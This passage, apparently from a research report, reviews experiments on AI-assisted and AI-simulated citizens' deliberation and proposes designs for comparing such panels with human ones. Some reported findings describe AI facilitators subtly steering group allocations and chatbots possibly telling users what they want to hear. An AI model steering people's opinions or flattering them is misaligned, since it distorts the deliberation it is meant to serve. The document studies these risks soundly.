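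Variation also depends on the kind of answer a panel has to give. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied punitive damages decisions by more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. Discussion raised the awards, which they attribute to arguments for higher awards being more persuasive. It also made the already erratic dollar amounts less predictable. When juries instead rated the severity of punishment on a scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

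These results are compatible with the consistency of the online juries because a dollar award has no upper limit, so one persuasive juror can multiply it. The city should expect panels to differ more when they set the amount of the road charge than when they adopt or reject a fixed amount, so it needs a separate baseline for each task.

An experiment without any deliberation gives the clearest evidence of what social influence alone can do. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose independently. Others were placed in one of eight parallel "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

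The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. To measure it without social influence, they randomly split the independent participants into two groups, calculated the same difference, and averaged it over 1,000 splits. The worlds differed more than these groups did. They differed even more in a second experiment, which made earlier choices more visible by listing songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

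The size of the effect may not carry over to panels, because download counts contain no reasons and nobody in the experiment could answer an argument, but the method does carry over. Organisers can average the distance between every pair of human teams, then repeatedly split one team's panels into random halves to see how much distance arises from sampling alone. Each half contains fewer panels than the full set and gives a noisier result, so organisers should compare it with equally small samples from the other teams.

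*We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes 36 workshops on AI in public services between July and November 2025, a rare example of many public deliberations on one question. Nesta, a British research foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to the workshops, half of which met online and half in person. All the workshops used the same 3.5-hour plan, material and core team of facilitators. Attitudes changed by a similar amount in both formats, on average by 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

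Nesta's statistical model let each workshop have its own average, which is the first step towards measuring how much panels vary. But Nesta used this only to make the comparison between formats more reliable, and published no estimate of the variation. Nesta does not claim to have proved the two formats identical, but if online panels turn out to be equivalent, their lower cost would make it easier to run enough of them to measure that variation.

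A larger American experiment by Esterling and colleagues, described by Thompson and colleagues, randomly assigned 2,793 people at 19 town halls to tables of about eight, making roughly 350 small groups. It was designed to study how individuals persuade one another, but a similar design could measure how much verdicts vary if every table voted. Differences between tables at the same town hall would reflect their different members and conversations, while differences between town halls would also reflect the effect of place.

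Deliberative polls can show how well people's initial opinions predict their final ones. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online polls spanning 32 countries, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. It used Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when people's order on a question stays the same and falls as pairs of people change places. On 97% of opinion questions in one poll and 93% in the other, τ was lower among people who deliberated than among people who only answered the surveys. If members of city panels change places in the same way, counting the initial supporters will predict the verdict less well than a simple majority scheme implies. A survey-only group is also worth including, because some people change their answers between surveys without deliberating.

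### Separating the sources of variation

Panels vary because of their composition, briefing and facilitator, and because of chance events in the discussion. Organisers can estimate how much each factor contributes by comparing panels that share some factors but not others. Suppose they measure each panel's support for the charge from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation across reference panels is 2, so the variance is 4. If the factors act independently, their variances add up to 4.

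| What the panels have in common | Variance among them | Source of the added variance |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing, facilitator and initial mix of opinions | 1.2 | Chance within the discussion: 1.2 |
| Briefing and facilitator | 2.8 | Composition: 1.6 |
| Briefing | 3.2 | Facilitator: 0.4 |
| None of these | 4.0 | Briefing: 0.8 |

To obtain these figures, organisers could commission ten briefings from separate teams, hire ten facilitators, and assign both to panels at random, so that each facilitator works with several briefings. They would draw new members for every panel and survey them in advance, so that some panels could start with the same number of supporters, such as seven out of twelve. A mixed-effects model, like the one Nesta used for its workshops, can then estimate all the variances together.

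Panels with the same mix of opinions can still differ in other ways, such as how confident or knowledgeable their members are, so some of the variance in the first row comes from composition. Reconvening the same panels under new pseudonyms would help to separate this part from the rest, at least online. Organisers should also repeat some combinations of briefing and facilitator, because a facilitator may work well with one briefing and badly with another, and the variances would then not simply add up.

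Another group could receive the briefing without meeting, which would show how much of the briefing's effect depends on discussion. Thompson and colleagues cite an Irish deliberation from 2011 in which such a group changed its opinions less than the people who deliberated.

Knowing the source of the variation is useful because some kinds average out over many panels and others do not. If a set contains n panels and divides them evenly among b briefings and f facilitators, the variance of its average is

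0.8/b + 0.4/f + 2.8/n

| Panels | Briefings | Facilitators | Standard deviation of the set's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.38 |

Running 900 more panels with the same briefing and facilitator barely reduces the standard deviation, because all the panels share any slant from that briefing and facilitator. Using ten briefings and ten facilitators reduces it by about two thirds without adding panels.

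Organisers also need several briefings to estimate how much briefings vary. Three give a very rough estimate, even if organisers run so many panels that they know each briefing's average exactly. If those averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between briefings would run from about half to six times the estimate. With ten briefings, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. For the same reason, the three Scottish juries show that large differences can occur but not how large they usually are.

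The right baseline depends on what the AI system does. If it only helps with drafting, and both kinds of panel use the same set of briefings and facilitators, differences between briefings affect both equally and cannot explain a gap in verdicts. If members get their information from the AI system instead of a briefing, the gap should be compared with how much verdicts change when one good human briefing replaces another. But panels that use the same model all share its slant, as panels given the same briefing would, so running more of them will not average it out.

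## Comparing AI-assisted panels with human-only panels

Once a city knows how much its human panels differ from one another, it can test whether AI help changes outcomes by more than that. Besides the AI-assisted panels and the reference panels, the city needs a third set with the same limited resources as the AI-assisted panels but no AI. Without this third set, the city couldn't tell whether a difference in outcomes came from the AI system or from the reference panels' additional time, larger staff and better briefings.

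### A design with three arms

Suppose the city randomly assigns panels to three arms, which are the groups the experiment compares. The ordinary panels are the one-day panels from the earlier example, and the reference panels are the nine-day ones. The AI-assisted panels have one day and the same leaflet as the ordinary panels, but they also use an AI system.

| Panels | Adopt charge | Adopt with exemptions | Reject charge | Divergent outcome | Approve street closure |
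|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | 34% | 24% | 37% | 5% | 26% |
| AI-assisted | 58% | 30% | 8% | 4% | 42% |
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 18% | 2% | 50% |

AI help slightly reduced divergent outcomes, from 5% in the ordinary panels to 4%. Organisers who left out the ordinary panels would miss this reduction and see only that divergent outcomes are twice as common with AI help as in the reference panels.

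If the ordinary panels had matched the reference panels, AI help would have caused the whole gap between the AI-assisted and reference panels. If they had instead matched the AI-assisted panels, the AI system would have had no effect, and the gap would have come from the shortage of time and information.

For each outcome, organisers can calculate how much of the gap AI help has closed:

share of gap closed = (a − h) / (r − h)

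where h, a and r are the rates in the ordinary, AI-assisted and reference panels. The share is 0 if AI help changes nothing, 1 if it brings panels exactly to the reference rate, and negative if it moves them the wrong way. It is 0.67 for the street closure and 0.33 for divergent outcomes. For adopting the charge it is 1.5, because ordinary panels fall 16 points short of the reference rate and AI help adds 24. Like the low rejection rate discussed earlier, this overshoot points to better information or steering.

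The share is unreliable when the gap is small or poorly measured. With 100 panels in each arm, the 90% interval for the 16-point gap runs from about 5 to 27 points, so organisers should report the three rates alongside the share.

The total variation distance from the reference panels falls from 0.22 without AI to 0.10 with it. A small experiment would tend to understate this improvement, because the upward bias in measured distance is larger when the true distance is small. With 50 panels in each arm, the measured distances would average about 0.24 without AI and 0.16 with it.

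### Keeping the arms comparable

Organisers should assign whole panels to an arm. If only half the members of a panel used a chatbot, they would pass its arguments on to the rest in discussion. Organisers can also form panels in sets of three with a similar initial mix of opinions, and assign one panel from each set to each arm.

Nine-day panels will lose more members than one-day panels, and probably different ones. To avoid this, organisers can recruit only people who are free for all nine days, and only then tell them which arm they are in. The sample will be less typical of the city, but equally so in every arm. Some people will still leave, and a single departure can mean that a whole group is dropped from the analysis. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) excluded every group that lost a member. In the larger of its two studies, 796 people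 joined and 675 finished.

Every panel needs the same question and the same ballot. If an AI drafter could add an option, such as a charge that applies only in winter, the AI-assisted panels could reach a verdict unavailable to the human-only panels. Panels can put such ideas in a written recommendation, which coders then classify without knowing which type of panel wrote it.

The time AI-assisted panels spend using the system should also count as part of the same day that human-only panels get. Li and colleagues handled this well in their experiment on self-reflection by giving the writing and video groups the same seven minutes as the chatbot groups.

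Talking to a chatbot might affect people whatever the topic, so Hewitt and colleagues assigned a quarter of their participants to chat with the same AI models about travel. This control was especially important because half of the study's topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and talking to one could change people's views on that. A city could add a similar fourth arm, although if its panels were discussing a road charge, cooking would be a safer chat topic than travel.

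Blind coding is harder when the coder is a language model. Li and colleagues used the same model, Gemma 4, to run the chatbot and to score the discussions. They checked the scores against a second model and against human coders on 108 messages, and found good agreement. Still, a model may give higher scores to the style of argument it has encouraged, so using a different model for scoring would be safer.

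Finally, organisers should preregister the experiment by publishing the plan before they collect data. The plan should fix the equivalence margin, the distance measure, the coding categories, the rules for excluding panels and the version of the AI model. Many of the existing findings closest to the distributional claim come from exploratory analyses.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They built it at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine. It works as follows:

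1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several statements.
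5. Members rank these statements themselves and privately write criticisms of the one that comes top.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and members rank those.
7. Members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs, so near-identical statements do not split the vote. Suppose seven members of a road-charge panel want exemptions and five want a plain charge, and the system has written two similar statements in favour of exemptions. If each member had a single vote, the seven might divide four to three between those two statements, and the plain charge would win with five. In paired comparisons, either exemption statement beats the plain charge by seven to five.

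To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement of theirs that their group preferred. Members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI system, and preferred the AI statement 56% of the time. The AI statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' statements 105, but endorsement of the AI statements was still stronger after adjusting for length.

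This result shows that an AI drafter can win slightly more approval than a briefly trained volunteer, but not how it compares with a professional mediator or whether the AI and human statements recommend the same policies.

The evidence on opinions bears more directly on the distributional claim. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points after AI mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

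Those unmediated groups are the nearest equivalent to ordinary human panels, but their members never talked to each other. The experiment therefore shows that mediation had more effect than reading, but it didn't test mediation against conversation. The AI may not have been essential either, since in an exploratory analysis opinions converged to a similar extent when a group preferred its human mediator's statement.

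Convergence could also change a panel's decision. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Suppose a road-charge panel starts at seven to five in favour and AI mediation moves it to eight to four. Under majority rule the panel adopts the charge either way, but if adoption requires eight votes, mediation changes the decision.

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were representative of the UK population. Small groups met for an hour a week for three weeks, and all of them considered the same nine questions. This is a rare case of many AI-assisted groups deliberating on the same questions. On five of the nine, opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, the share of participants who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted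 to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

A consistent shift might mean that people had thought the question through, or that the same system had influenced every group. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards one side when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. But this check would miss a lean that was equal in all groups, because opinions could then shift everywhere without producing a relationship. A comparison with human-mediated groups answering the same nine questions would have been a better test. The assembly also lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding of a real one, so its results cannot show what well-resourced groups would have concluded.

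### Whether a preferred statement is an agreement

Critics of the Habermas Machine argue that it produces something other than deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that participants never deal with one another directly. Sætra thinks much of the value of deliberation comes from friction between people, and points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents.

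Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the system combines people's preferences, when deliberation should let people defend and revise their reasons in public. The process also has to end in a group statement, so a group cannot conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. According to Palomo Hernández, this requirement rests on a misreading of Habermas, who thought participants must be open to agreement but need not reach it.

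Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This answers part of Palomo Hernández's objection, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret as a verdict. All twelve members of a panel might endorse a statement that most of them support the road charge and some worry about night-shift workers, and the city would still not know whether to grant exemptions.

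Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with human mediators. The system uses a simulated election to pick the statements it predicts members will like, and Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that this step contributed most to the high ratings. The criticism applies less well to the changes in opinion, because the researchers trained the system to win approval for statements, not to change anyone's mind.

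An AI drafter may also leave out minority views. With the Habermas Machine, minority opinions made up 29% of the average divided group and received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so they were not underrepresented. Other systems may do worse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research in which summaries by language models systematically underrepresented minorities. The paper concludes that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but not yet that they work reliably elsewhere.

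A three-arm experiment could settle some of this dispute. If friction between people changes what they conclude, panels that use the Habermas Machine should reach different verdicts from panels that argue in person. If the verdicts match, Sætra could still say participants missed something valuable, but a city interested only in the outcome would have less reason to worry.

### DeliberationBench

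*DeliberationBench*, which shares its name with an unrelated paper, is the only one of these experiments with a well-resourced human standard. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six AI models and one of the twelve topics that the 65 poll proposals covered. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation of about ten minutes. The researchers then compared the average change in each proposal's rating with the change in the original poll.

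The two sets of changes were significantly associated for proposals on both American politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had chatted about travel. This suggests that discussing the topic moved opinions in the direction of the polls, and that simply talking to a chatbot did not.

Changes in opinion can be correlated across two methods even when opinions end up in different places. For example, if deliberative polls raised support for three proposals by 4, 8 and 12 points, and chatbots raised it by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect, but the chatbots would have produced only a quarter of the change.

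The standard deviation of opinion rose after the chats, by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the chats. The experiment therefore gives some support to the claim that AI help moves average opinion in the right direction, but is evidence against the stronger claim that the two methods leave opinions equally spread out.

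The increase was not significantly larger than among the people who chatted about travel (p = 0.07), which weakens the evidence on spread. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that these participants talked only to a chatbot, whereas participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them. If so, a panel whose members consult a chatbot and then meet might behave more like a deliberative poll.

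The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 as much less enjoyable than some of the others. A city's choice of model may therefore matter less than it feared, but using several models may not average out a slant that they share.

### Facilitators in live discussions

Parisi and colleagues studied groups whose members did talk to each other. Their two studies had 879 participants in total, in groups of three. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget between three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and then divided it again. Their answers determined how the researchers donated $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence.

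The larger study compared discussion without a facilitator to discussion with one of two kinds of AI facilitator. One kind mainly summarised, while the other followed a list of principles and stepped in when, for example, a group agreed without giving reasons. Neither significantly increased consensus, though there was little room for an increase because most groups agreed closely anyway.

The facilitators changed where the money went. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was a third. Groups with the principles-based facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. For instance, if one member of a road-charge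 panel suggests a fee of $40 and the facilitator includes it in a summary, the others may start arguing about $40 instead of $10.

Many participants who preferred a facilitator said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participants did not share speaking turns any more evenly. A city could not rely on members' satisfaction to detect steering, and a study that measured only consensus would also have missed it.

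These were exploratory findings, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect changes in consensus. Their formula for the number of groups is

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect they wanted to detect, in standard deviations, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the desired power. For the larger study, z₁ is 2.24, z₂ is 0.84 and d is 0.19, which gives 264 groups. After dropouts they had 225. The formula assumes that each group experiences every condition, which saves participants but would not suit a city's panels, because a panel that has already debated the road charge can't start again.

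The charity studies compare AI-assisted discussion with ordinary discussion, and suggest that AI help can change outcomes. The Global Fund for Women received less with a facilitator than without one, but the studies had no better-resourced human group, so we can't tell which amount is closer to what such a group would have chosen.

Tasks with a correct answer avoid this problem. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choosing the best of several candidates were correct 56.5% of the time with an AI facilitator and 32.6% without one. This improvement may not carry over to a decision about a road charge, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

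A facilitator might help groups on such tasks by getting members to share what they know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, while human facilitators made no significant difference. The human facilitators were therefore a weak comparison, and outperforming them would not show that AI can replace a skilled professional.

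A small pilot shows why a comparison with human-only groups is necessary. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, had 16 students in the Netherlands discuss climate policies in groups of four. When an AI facilitator looked for common ground, more students moved further in their group's initial direction than when an AI system introduced missing viewpoints. But ordinary discussion can also push groups towards an extreme. The pilot had no human-only groups, so it cannot show whether the search for common ground increased this shift or merely failed to prevent it.

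### Reflection before discussion

Besides the quality of discussion, Li and colleagues recorded opinions at three points. From start to finish, participants changed their position on a seven-point scale by an average of 0.73 points after reflecting with the chatbot, 0.76 after reflecting in writing and 0.79 after watching the video. The direction of change did not differ between conditions either. On average, participants became more opposed to police use of live facial recognition and to work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

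About 30% of participants changed their answer while reflecting with the chatbot, compared with 17% while watching the video, but the video groups caught up during the discussion. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot does not systematically steer people. The result is encouraging, but they did not test for equivalence, so a modest difference in final opinions remains possible.

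In all three conditions, discussion brought the most extreme members of a group closer together, by 0.56 points after the chatbot and 0.37 after the video. This fits the idea that the wider spread in *DeliberationBench* came from the lack of other people. The evidence is only indirect, though, because Li and colleagues designed their chatbot to ask questions without supplying arguments.

The writing exercise was a particularly useful comparison because it helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of stopping to think. A city could do the same by giving its human-only panels a printed list of the AI system's questions.

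### What is still missing

| Experiment | Comparison condition | Well-resourced standard | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Volunteer mediators, or no mediator | None | Preferred statements, individual opinions |
| *DeliberationBench* | Chat about travel | Earlier deliberative polls | Individual opinions |
| Charity allocation | Discussion without a facilitator | None | Individual allocations |
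| Self-reflection | Video or writing before discussion | None | Quality of discussion, individual opinions |
| Choosing a candidate | Discussion without a facilitator | A known correct answer | Group decisions |

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to well-resourced human deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues took their standard from the archived polls instead. No experiment included both such a standard and ordinary human groups discussing the same questions, so none can show how far AI help closes the gap between them.

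Group verdicts on contested questions are also missing. Researchers mostly recorded what individuals thought after a discussion, and the one experiment in the table that counted group decisions used a task with a correct answer. Nobody estimated how often groups would adopt, amend or reject the same policy. Nor did anyone count divergent outcomes or set a margin in advance for how closely AI-assisted outcomes should match human ones.

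The virtual citizens' assembly would be the easiest of these experiments to extend. Researchers could put the same nine questions to 200 people in groups with human facilitators, and to another 200 who also had expert witnesses and several weekends to deliberate. If every group of five ended with a vote on a fixed ballot, each condition would produce about 40 group decisions per question. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points in how often groups adopt a policy, but not the 8-point difference in the road-charge example.

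## Testing AI agents that replace the participants

A city could run thousands of AI-agent panels on the road charge before it had recruited its first twelve residents. Researchers could also restart a panel of agents from the same point, which is impossible with residents, to measure how much its verdict varies by chance. Running this many panels would remove the main practical obstacle in the experiments with people, which had too few groups on any one question.

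But repetition only makes an estimate more precise. With 10,000 agent panels, organisers would know the agents' adoption rate to within about one percentage point and still not know how far it was from the residents' rate.

Testers have to check whether the agents start with the opinions residents hold, whether they respond to one another, and whether their final outcomes have the right distribution. Checking only the final outcomes is risky because errors can cancel out. Suppose agents start out too favourable to the charge and drift away from it whatever anyone says. They might finish at the same level of support as the human panels, but the same drift could produce a mismatch on the next question. It makes sense to check the final outcomes last because only they require expensive reference panels. An existing opinion survey is enough to check the starting opinions, and checking whether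 agents respond to one another requires no human participants.

### Whether agents start with the right opinions

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, carried out all three checks in South Korea with six language models. They began with 640 personas, which are profiles of imaginary citizens, each with an age, sex, region, education, occupation and short life story. Answering for each persona, a model chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, taken from national surveys of 3,008 and 2,800 people.

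For the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the human share by an average of 31 percentage points. The other five models differed by 23 to 31 points. Nearly every GPT-6-sol persona preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people.

Errors of this size would greatly change how often a panel has a majority for a given option. When asked which climate technology the government should favour, 51% of people and 12% of personas chose renewable energy over recycling. If organisers drew twelve people at random, a majority would favour renewables about 41% of the time. With twelve personas, this would happen about once in 6,000 draws.

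The personas were also too alike. On questions with eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, but two such personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the personas showed the correct group as more supportive 49 times and the wrong group 51 times, so they were not merely exaggerating real differences.

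GPT-6-sol's average gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 points when the persona included age, sex, education and region. Using the full profile did not reduce the gap further, leaving it at 31 points.

Agents that represent real people have a similar problem. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and then joins discussions on the user's behalf. The average cosine similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 when agents wrote from their stored notes and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and the users who completed those interviews may already have had more distinctive views.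 Still, asking people about the road charge itself is probably more useful than giving an agent a detailed account of their lives.

### What a sealed monologue shows

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent read the discussion so far and spoke once per round for three rounds. The agents answered one another's points, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. On six of the seven questions tested this way, an even split became a clear majority.

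The transcripts can't confirm that this is persuasion, even though it looks like it, because an agent that announces a change of mind after hearing a good argument might have changed its mind without it. The researchers therefore ran the same agents again in sealed monologues, in which each agent spoke as often as before but saw only its own earlier words.

The debate and monologue groups finished in nearly the same place. For five of the six models, the 90% interval for the average difference between them lay within half an agent out of six, so by the logic of equivalence testing the two were equivalent within that margin. Asking GPT-6-sol's agents the question again without any speaking changed only 16% of answers and left the groups close to an even split. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from agents producing arguments and then reading them back.

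Hearing other agents still had some effect on individual groups. GPT-6-sol's personas were divided on only one question, whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. On that question, a group's debate and monologue results differed by 1.2 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did. Across all questions, the excess was 0.32 agents. These effects moved groups in different directions and largely cancelled out in the average, so a study of outcome distributions should compare individual groups as well as averages.

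Two further results suggest that the outcome depends more on the model and the instructions than on who is in the group. On six of the seven questions, groups reached similar outcomes whether all six agents, three or none had started in favour. In the decision schemes described earlier, the chance of adoption rises with the number of initial supporters, but here it would barely change. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers added one line reminding each GPT-6-sol agent of its starting position, the share that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other models it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. Researchers could therefore change how open-minded a panel appears by adding or deleting one sentence.

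None of this showed up in the scores for discussion quality. Two language models rated the justifications in the debates at 1.95 out of 3 and those in the monologues at 2.15. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored about as well as the others, or better, on most measures.

The transcripts may still be useful as a source of arguments. The average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. A city could use agent panels to look for arguments missing from its briefing, although Jang and colleagues had no data on whether real people would raise the same arguments.

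### Recreating the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two partly finished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among participants who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0%, then 59.3%, then 59.2%.

These percentages leave out undecided people, so they don't reflect a large change. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation helped about a third of the panel make up their minds, and they divided in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

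Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey, giving each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in 83 groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

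| Panel | At start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
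| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were close to the real panel after the information stage and then moved 18 points away during discussion, so they would have seemed fairly accurate in a study that ended before the discussion. Monologues again ended close to the debates, differing by at most 9 points.

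The agents reproduced differences between groups better than the personas had. The models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where real groups differed by more than 5 points. Information about each person's party may have helped. But the models' estimates of support within each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

When asked directly, all six models correctly stated that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. When Jang and colleagues repeated the simulation with a fictional name for the plant, no model's result moved more than 2 points closer to the real panel's.

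They also tested how much agents trust one another, by showing each agent the same argument against its current position with different labels. In GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. Real participants may also trust experts more than strangers, but agents that discount an argument merely because another participant made it are badly suited to deliberation.

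Giving each agent the real respondent's first answer brought the final results closer to the real panel's, and five of the six models then ended with a majority for resuming. This was mostly because agents took whichever side they were given. When that side conflicted with an agent's own view after reading the summaries, the agent still ended on it at least 88% of the time.

With "undecided" as a third option, the total variation distance between the simulated and real panels after discussion was 0.13 to 0.29. Two samples from the same distribution would be about 0.03 apart by chance. This is a demanding baseline, because two human panels would probably differ by more than that. The invented human teams for the road charge were up to 0.12 apart. If real panels on Shin-Kori varied as much, the most accurate model's distance of 0.13 would be only slightly outside the human range, but we can't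 check this because there was only one real panel.

### Good discussion with too little disagreement

Flechtner tested AI-agent panels on a wider range of questions in a 2026 study published in several versions, one of them titled *Can LLMs deliberate?* The study used 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, 11 combinations of models and settings, and three sets of instructions. Each topic was run five times with every setup and set of instructions, for a total of 1,980 runs. In each run, five agents answered a survey twice. In 1,320 runs, they discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys. In the other 660 they did not, which showed how much answers changed without discussion.

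| Measure | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Distance between members before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

A program that scores features such as justification and respect rated the agents' discussions about as highly as those in a European deliberative poll. Agents may have more difficulty with other aspects of discussion, such as storytelling. In an early test, *Towards Deliberating Agents*, GPT-4o scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning but 2.43 for storytelling, whereas people usually tell stories well and struggle to justify their views. An agent panel on the road charge might therefore discuss the air-quality statistics thoroughly but include no account of a child's asthma attack.

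The Deliberative Reason Index, the measure of fit between reasons and preferences, rose for agents only when their instructions described good deliberation in detail, and it rose about 30% as much as it did for people. Even with those instructions, the true average rise could be zero, because an interval that allowed for differences between topics ran from −0.004 to 0.076. The largest rise, 0.24, was on replacing a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

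Before discussion, agents were about a third as far apart as people. Mixing models from different companies raised the distance to about 9.5, still only half the distance between people. Discussion brought people closer together but moved agents slightly further apart. Flechtner reports that agents rarely defended incompatible positions, and that apparent disagreements usually came from agents developing different parts of a shared view.

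In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner tried to fix this by giving the agents different views. For each of three topics, a program sorted real participants into five clusters by their opinions, and a language model wrote a persona for each cluster. The distance between agents before discussion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the Deliberative Reason Index did not rise. Members of human assemblies on these topics came to agree more about both reasons and policies, especially policies. The agents came to agree more about reasons, but their agreement about policies did not change.

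The pilot gave every cluster one seat in five, whatever its size. On Swiss healthcare, one cluster contained a single person out of 56 and another contained 21. Giving rare views so many seats probably helps explain why the agents disagreed more than people did. The pilot also instructed agents to adopt their viewpoint consistently, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

Diverse starting positions have helped on other tasks. Cambridge Language Sciences' *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that debate between agents with similar initial answers only reinforced the majority answer. Starting with varied answers and having models state their confidence improved the results. When a question has a right answer, a varied set is more likely to include it. A panel on the road charge also has to decide how much each consideration matters, and variety alone may not help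 with that.

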